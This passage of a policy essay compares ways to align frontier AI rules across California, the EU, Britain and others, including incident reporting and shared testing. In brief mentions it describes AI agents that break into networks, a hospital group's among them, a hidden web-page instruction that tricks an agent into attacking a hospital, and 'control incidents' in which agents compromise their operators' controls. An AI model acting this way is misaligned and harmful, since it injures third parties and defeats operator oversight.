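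Outside ratings suggest that common industry practice was a low standard. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI gave the best company 34% for risk management. These groups want stricter rules and chose their own criteria, so their exact grades matter less than their shared finding of serious weaknesses. Most of the binding duties also had not yet taken effect when they did this work.

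Even full compliance might not make a model safe. CSIS cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warns that skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards. A law that requires a company to have and describe safeguards doesn't ensure that those safeguards will stop such attackers.

Copying can also spread a mistake. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of an incident, which did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so their laws would probably not have covered it either. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 only 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The EU's Code avoids this gap because its definition covers any serious cybersecurity breach.

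Supporters of the state laws can reply that a modest duty is easier to strengthen once it exists. Illinois has already added audits to California's template. If California corrects its definition of an incident, the other states can copy the correction as they copied the original. New York may not need a new statute, because its AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

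## Proposals for convergence, and the case for keeping regimes different

The rules for frontier developers have grown more alike mostly because legislators copied one another and the companies. Governments could also align the rules deliberately, through anything from a clause in one state's law to an international organisation with trade penalties. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call such deliberate overlap "regulatory interoperability" and hope it will stop companies from shopping around for a lenient regulator. Some proposals would stop this, but others could give companies a new set of rules to choose from.

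### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets a company comply with one law by complying with another. California's SB 53 has one for incident reports. According to the copy of the statute on the legal site CounselStack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" SB 53's. A developer can then tell the Office that it will follow the federal rule instead, and it violates SB 53 if it breaks that rule.

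The clause covers only incident reporting under federal rules, so a developer can't use it to avoid writing a safety framework or to substitute a report it has sent to the EU.

California had no obvious federal rule to designate when it passed the law. A possible candidate appeared on 16 October 2026, when three American agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. This definition is wider than California's because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But developers report such incidents to the government voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so California's Office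 could hardly treat the practices as equivalent to its own 15-day deadline.

A better candidate may come from a White House task force, which called incident reporting mandatory in October but specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The task force is now designing a reporting process and has until early February 2027 to make recommendations, based on the 120 days reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

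OpenAI wanted a much broader clause. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it encouraged California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed up to a parallel framework, and proposed using the EU's Code of Practice and testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (OpenAI, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without that clause.

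OpenAI had a point, because the Code is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. But signing the Code doesn't show that a company follows it. The other route, a testing agreement, was weaker still because it is voluntary and doesn't require a company to publish a framework. If either route had been enough, a developer could have chosen the agreement and ignored the Code. The blogger nomadsvagabonds (2025) called the request an attempt at regulatory arbitrage in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, and the criticism is fair on this point.

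A safer clause would compare duties one at a time and accept a foreign rule only if the company complied with it. California's clause on incident reports already works roughly like this. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI's position has also changed, and that by August 2026 it wanted California to amend SB 53 and favoured "compatible" state laws as a basis for national rules.

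### Mutual recognition of tests and audits

Mutual recognition requires at least two governments, unlike an equivalence clause, which one government can write alone. Each government accepts the other's test results or audit reports as evidence but decides for itself how to act on them. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of drug factories, while each still decides which drugs to approve. They signed their first agreement in 1998, but it didn't fully cover human medicines until 2019, after American officials had assessed the inspectors of every EU member state.

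Caputo and colleagues wanted Britain to accept foreign safety assurances in much this way, but acknowledged that no state could create such a system alone. Britain and Canada made a start in October 2026, when they agreed to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). However, neither country requires frontier developers to pass any test, so a recognised result could not yet satisfy any legal duty.

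If countries recognised each other's tests, developers would have less reason to withhold a model from a small country, but they would also have a reason to choose the most lenient tester. The EU has had this problem with medical devices, for which a certificate from one approved body is valid in every member state. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on a dangerous one and found a body willing to certify it.

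Other governments would find American test results especially hard to accept, because the benchmark for the voluntary federal review is classified, as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports. The EU's AI Office can't rely on a result it isn't allowed to see, and a hacking test wouldn't cover biological weapons.

Recognition also requires governments to trust one another. Reuters saw the end of Washington's block on British testing as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work (Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). A recognition agreement could commit each government to notify and consult the other before cutting off access.

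### Shared technical standards

Two governments can accept each other's tests more easily if both use the same method, which technical standards can supply. The main standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), CEN and CENELEC in Europe, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). World trade rules already require governments to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist, although it is unclear whether a model sold over the internet counts as a good.

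Several legal systems can use the same standard without a treaty. In the EU, a company that follows an officially accepted standard can be presumed to comply with the law, and a British medical or financial regulator could cite the same standard in its guidance. California gives standards less weight. Developers there must disclose which standards they have built into their frameworks, as IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* notes, but the law prescribes none, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The state's yearly review must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

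Faveri, who has helped compile a dataset of AI standards, counts more than 1,400. (Google's charitable arm paid for the interoperability report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules.) Many of the standards cover how a company manages itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to have a system for managing AI risks. An auditor can certify that system without finding out whether a particular model could help someone attack a power grid.

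For frontier models, governments need standards that specify how to run a test and which results are too dangerous. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, wants certified auditors and minimum testing standards like those in accounting. The comparison is encouraging because countries didn't have to agree completely on accounting rules. The United States still has its own, but since 2007 it has let foreign companies listed there use the international ones.

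Large markets may each write their own standard before they agree on a common one. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to set enforceable standards and independent auditors to check models against them before release. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) also lists "U.S. led" cooperation on common standards as a principle. If the European bodies had already chosen different tests by the time that cooperation began, developers would have to take both or wait for the two sides to reconcile them.

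### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes can compare testing methods while the standards bodies are still negotiating. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, set up an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early exercise, members tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Governments would need to understand such differences before accepting one another's tests.

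Much of the cooperation is between pairs of countries. Britain and the US agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and the US AI Safety Institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026 Britain signed an agreement with Australia to share information on frontier models and possibly exchange staff (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

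Joint testing has little direct effect on arbitrage because the institutes can't order a company to do anything, but it makes it harder for a developer to reassure one government about a danger that another has already found. It can also give smaller countries expertise they couldn't afford alone.

The arrangement depends heavily on Britain and on the consent of American companies. The US testing office, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year. That is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

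### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a much stronger system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries instead of companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country had adequate rules and enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that contained AI from uncertified countries or relied on it in their supply chains. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised AI chips.

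The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee air safety. The United States also rates foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new routes to the United States. An airline can't lift that restriction by improving its own planes, so it has a reason to press its government for better oversight.

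Certification would address relocation more directly than any other proposal. In the earlier invented example, a developer facing a training rule that would cost it $90 million would move abroad, because it would make $440 million a year by moving and only $390 million by complying. If the new host country were uncertified, the developer would also lose its $100 million in profits from the strict country. It would then make only $340 million by moving, so it would stay and comply.

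However, most frontier developers are already in the United States or China. If the inspectors failed the United States, other members would have to stop using American AI, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs or cut off their supply of chips. If the inspectors passed it to avoid this, certification would mean little. Customs officers also couldn't easily tell whether a foreign company had used an uncertified model to design a product. The system could work if the United States and China both wanted it, but it is a poor way to force either of them to join.

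### Clubs of like-minded states

A smaller group can start without waiting for everyone, and Lancieri and colleagues expect such cooperation mainly among American allies. Two groups with quite different aims formed in the autumn of 2026.

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call isn't binding and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the first signatories.

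The other group formed around the United States, which signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, on 15 November. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the declaration provides for working groups, and that the State Department has proposed one on "pro-innovation policy" and another on AI security. China objected to "exclusive groupings". Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates appear on both lists, so most of the countries asking for mandatory tests are outside the group that includes the United States, where most of the developers are based.

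A club reduces arbitrage if its members apply the same duties to every model sold in their markets, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that could do without one small country's market might not be able to do without the markets of all the members. But members have no direct power over a model that a company outside the club uses only internally.

Clubs of countries can also lose interest. The G7 created the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, and leading companies agreed to report on how they followed it. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complain in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that leaders at the 2025 summit in Canada talked mainly about growth and adoption.

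### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get a larger group to agree. It holds the presidency of the G20, which brings together the largest economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

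- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham models his proposal on the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports him as saying that small working groups agreed principles, which each country then put into effect. Under this approach, the EU could keep its AI Office and Britain its sectoral regulators. But after the crisis the G20 also created the Financial Stability Board, which publishes reviews of members' progress, and Downing Street has announced nothing comparable for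 AI.

The guardrails still lack detail. Burnham's team was working on them the weekend before he presented them to MPs, and Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thinks they need a great deal more work. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, adds that some in government expect countries to agree first on technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. A formal deal on regulation would come later, and the United States or China would probably resist it. Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late.

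At a 2026 meeting in North Carolina, G20 ministers unanimously endorsed a different approach, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. They backed American guidelines that favour sector-specific rules and advise against creating new AI regulators. Leaders are due to adopt these "Carolina Principles" formally in December. The principles are non-binding and commit members to little. The EU, for example, is a G20 member and has an AI Office.

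President Trump has also dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The other G20 leaders could go ahead without him. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that they adopted their 2025 declaration in Johannesburg without the United States. But a compact on frontier AI would lose much of its value without the government that has power over most of the developers.

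The second and third guardrails may offer some common ground. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal monitoring, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord is voluntary, but so is independent evaluation in Britain. Britain would have a stronger case for the guardrails abroad if it had already made them law.

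As it stands, the compact would do little to reduce arbitrage, because each country could turn the same principle into a strict duty or a weak one. It would do more if the working groups agreed on specific requirements, such as which incidents developers must report.

### One framework and one incident report

The EU, Britain and the United States would each have to change something different if they agreed to accept a single safety framework and a single incident report from Fernhill, the hypothetical developer whose agent broke into a hospital group's network.

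| | To accept one safety framework | To accept one incident report |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission treats the common framework as an adequate way to comply, or revises its Code to match | The AI Office accepts the common form |
| UK | Parliament requires developers to have a framework and names a body to judge it | Ministers use new cyber powers, if these extend to developers, or Parliament passes another law |
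| US federal government | Congress passes a frontier law and lets officials share unredacted frameworks abroad | Congress makes reporting compulsory and allows reports to go abroad |
| US states | California changes SB 53, because its equivalence clause doesn't cover frameworks; other states accept the same document | California designates the federal rule; other states accept the same form |

The incident report is the easier half. To satisfy everyone, Fernhill would send the first version within 72 hours, New York's deadline, and add the details the EU wants as they became available. It would then update the report every four weeks, as the EU's Code requires.

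The three governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction on a web page that tricks Fernhill's agent into attacking a hospital. Under the new American practices, that isn't a control incident, because an adversary instructed the agent. The EU would still want a report if a patient suffered serious harm. So the common form would have to cover both control incidents and cases of serious harm, and officials could sort them afterwards.

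Fernhill should send the same form to all three governments at once, rather than send it to one and rely on that government to tell the others. If Washington were the one, it might classify part of the report, or delay it as it delayed British testing. At the earlier assumed cost of $100,000 a report, replacing three reports with one would save Fernhill up to $200,000. Britain would also benefit, because a British authority would hear directly from the developer instead of depending on what the London hospital knew.

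A single framework is harder. Fernhill can already write one document that meets the EU's requirements and publish a redacted version in California. But the AI Office can question whether the framework is good enough, while California leaves that judgment to the developer. Negotiators would also have to deal with exclusions, such as California's for dangerous information already publicly available elsewhere.

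American legislators would have to accept a stricter rule if the common framework met the EU's standard, and the EU would have to give up one of its main safeguards if it met only California's. A more realistic agreement would standardise the document and the evidence behind it, and let each government judge them for itself. Fernhill would write the framework once, but the AI Office could still reject it.

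### Which proposals need a central regulator

A country can join most of these schemes without an AI regulator. California, for example, gave its equivalence decision to an emergency office. But a country needs someone with authority over developers if it wants to act on what it learns about a model.

| Proposal | Would sectoral regulators be enough? | What else a country would need for frontier models |
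|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | Yes, within each field | One office with power to judge other countries' rules on models |
| Mutual recognition | Yes, for products such as medical devices | A trusted tester, and an authority that can act on the results |
| Shared standards | Yes, each can cite the same standard | A body that applies the standard to developers |
| Joint testing | Yes, if the testers share their findings | A technical institute with access to models |
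| Certification of countries | Probably not | An authority that can inspect every frontier developer and enforce the rules |
| Club or political agreement | Yes, for promises about uses of AI | New legal powers if the promises cover developers |

Britain could already take part in joint testing and shared standards, but it would probably fail a serious inspection under Trager's scheme because none of its regulators has general authority over AI developers. A law limited to frontier AI could fix this without creating a regulator for all AI, as long as one body had the power to enforce it.

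### The case for keeping regimes different

Nobody yet knows how best to regulate frontier models, which is a good reason for countries to try different approaches. After the July 2026 break-ins, critics of California's narrow definition of an incident could point to the EU's wider one. If a 2025 treaty had committed every country to California's definition, the critics would have had no better law to suggest copying.

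Separate regulators can also catch one another's mistakes. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed a day later. The American regulator, which had originally certified the plane, grounded it a day after that. Most countries had relied on the American certificate, so one regulator's error had put the plane in service around the world. Because these countries had kept the power to decide for themselves, they could ground it without waiting for the American regulator.

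The Yale law professor Roberta Romano made a similar argument about banks in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Countries had agreed on common rules for how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses. Under the 2004 version, a bank could need just $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, compared with $8 for every $100 lent to an unrated company. The rules encouraged banks in many countries to make similar investments, so they lost money together when the ratings proved wrong.

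The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose British and American testers each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If their methods are completely independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they use one standard test, both will miss it 30% of the time. Real tests would fall somewhere in between, but standardizing them would lose much of the benefit of having two testers.

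Harmonised rules may also favour the companies too much, because a developer that wants weaker rules has to win the argument only once if all countries share them. Lancieri and colleagues think the greatest risk is that companies will persuade governments to harmonise on a permissive approach. The Carolina Principles lend some support to this view. The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* notes that the American position largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted, and every G20 member endorsed it.

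Once countries have agreed on a rule, they may struggle to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 is too hard to update. Amending a treaty would also require the agreement of many governments, any of which could hold out for something in return.

### When one country's experiment endangers another

These arguments work best where a bad policy mostly hurts the people who chose it. If Colorado regulates hiring software badly, most of the harm falls on job applicants there, and Colorado voters can demand a change. But a country that lets frontier developers guard their model weights poorly also endangers hospitals abroad, whose patients have no vote on its laws. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he joined the September call because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international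 cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if it becomes dangerous. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains their view that no company can slow down alone without letting its rivals get ahead. The same applies to countries. They might learn a lot about audits by trying different policies, but separate policies can't produce restraint that each country will accept only if the others do too.

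The reply is persuasive for a few duties, such as protecting model weights, reporting serious incidents and letting independent experts test models for catastrophic dangers. It doesn't justify a common rule on hiring software or chatbots for children. Even for those few duties, governments can reduce the risk of a shared mistake by agreeing on a minimum and letting any country go further. If the minimum turns out to be too weak, stricter countries are still protected within their own markets, though not against a model that escapes elsewhere.

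Mutual recognition needs more care, because a government that must accept a foreign test gives up the right to demand a better one. Each government should be able to suspend recognition in an emergency, a power similar to the one Caputo and colleagues wanted Britain to keep. The agreement could also expire after a few years unless the members renewed it, so that no single government could preserve an outdated test by refusing to change it.

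Of the proposals for convergence, sharing incident reports is the least likely to lead regulators into the same error, because the reports help them find where their rules have failed. Governments could start there while their institutes continue to test the same models in different ways.
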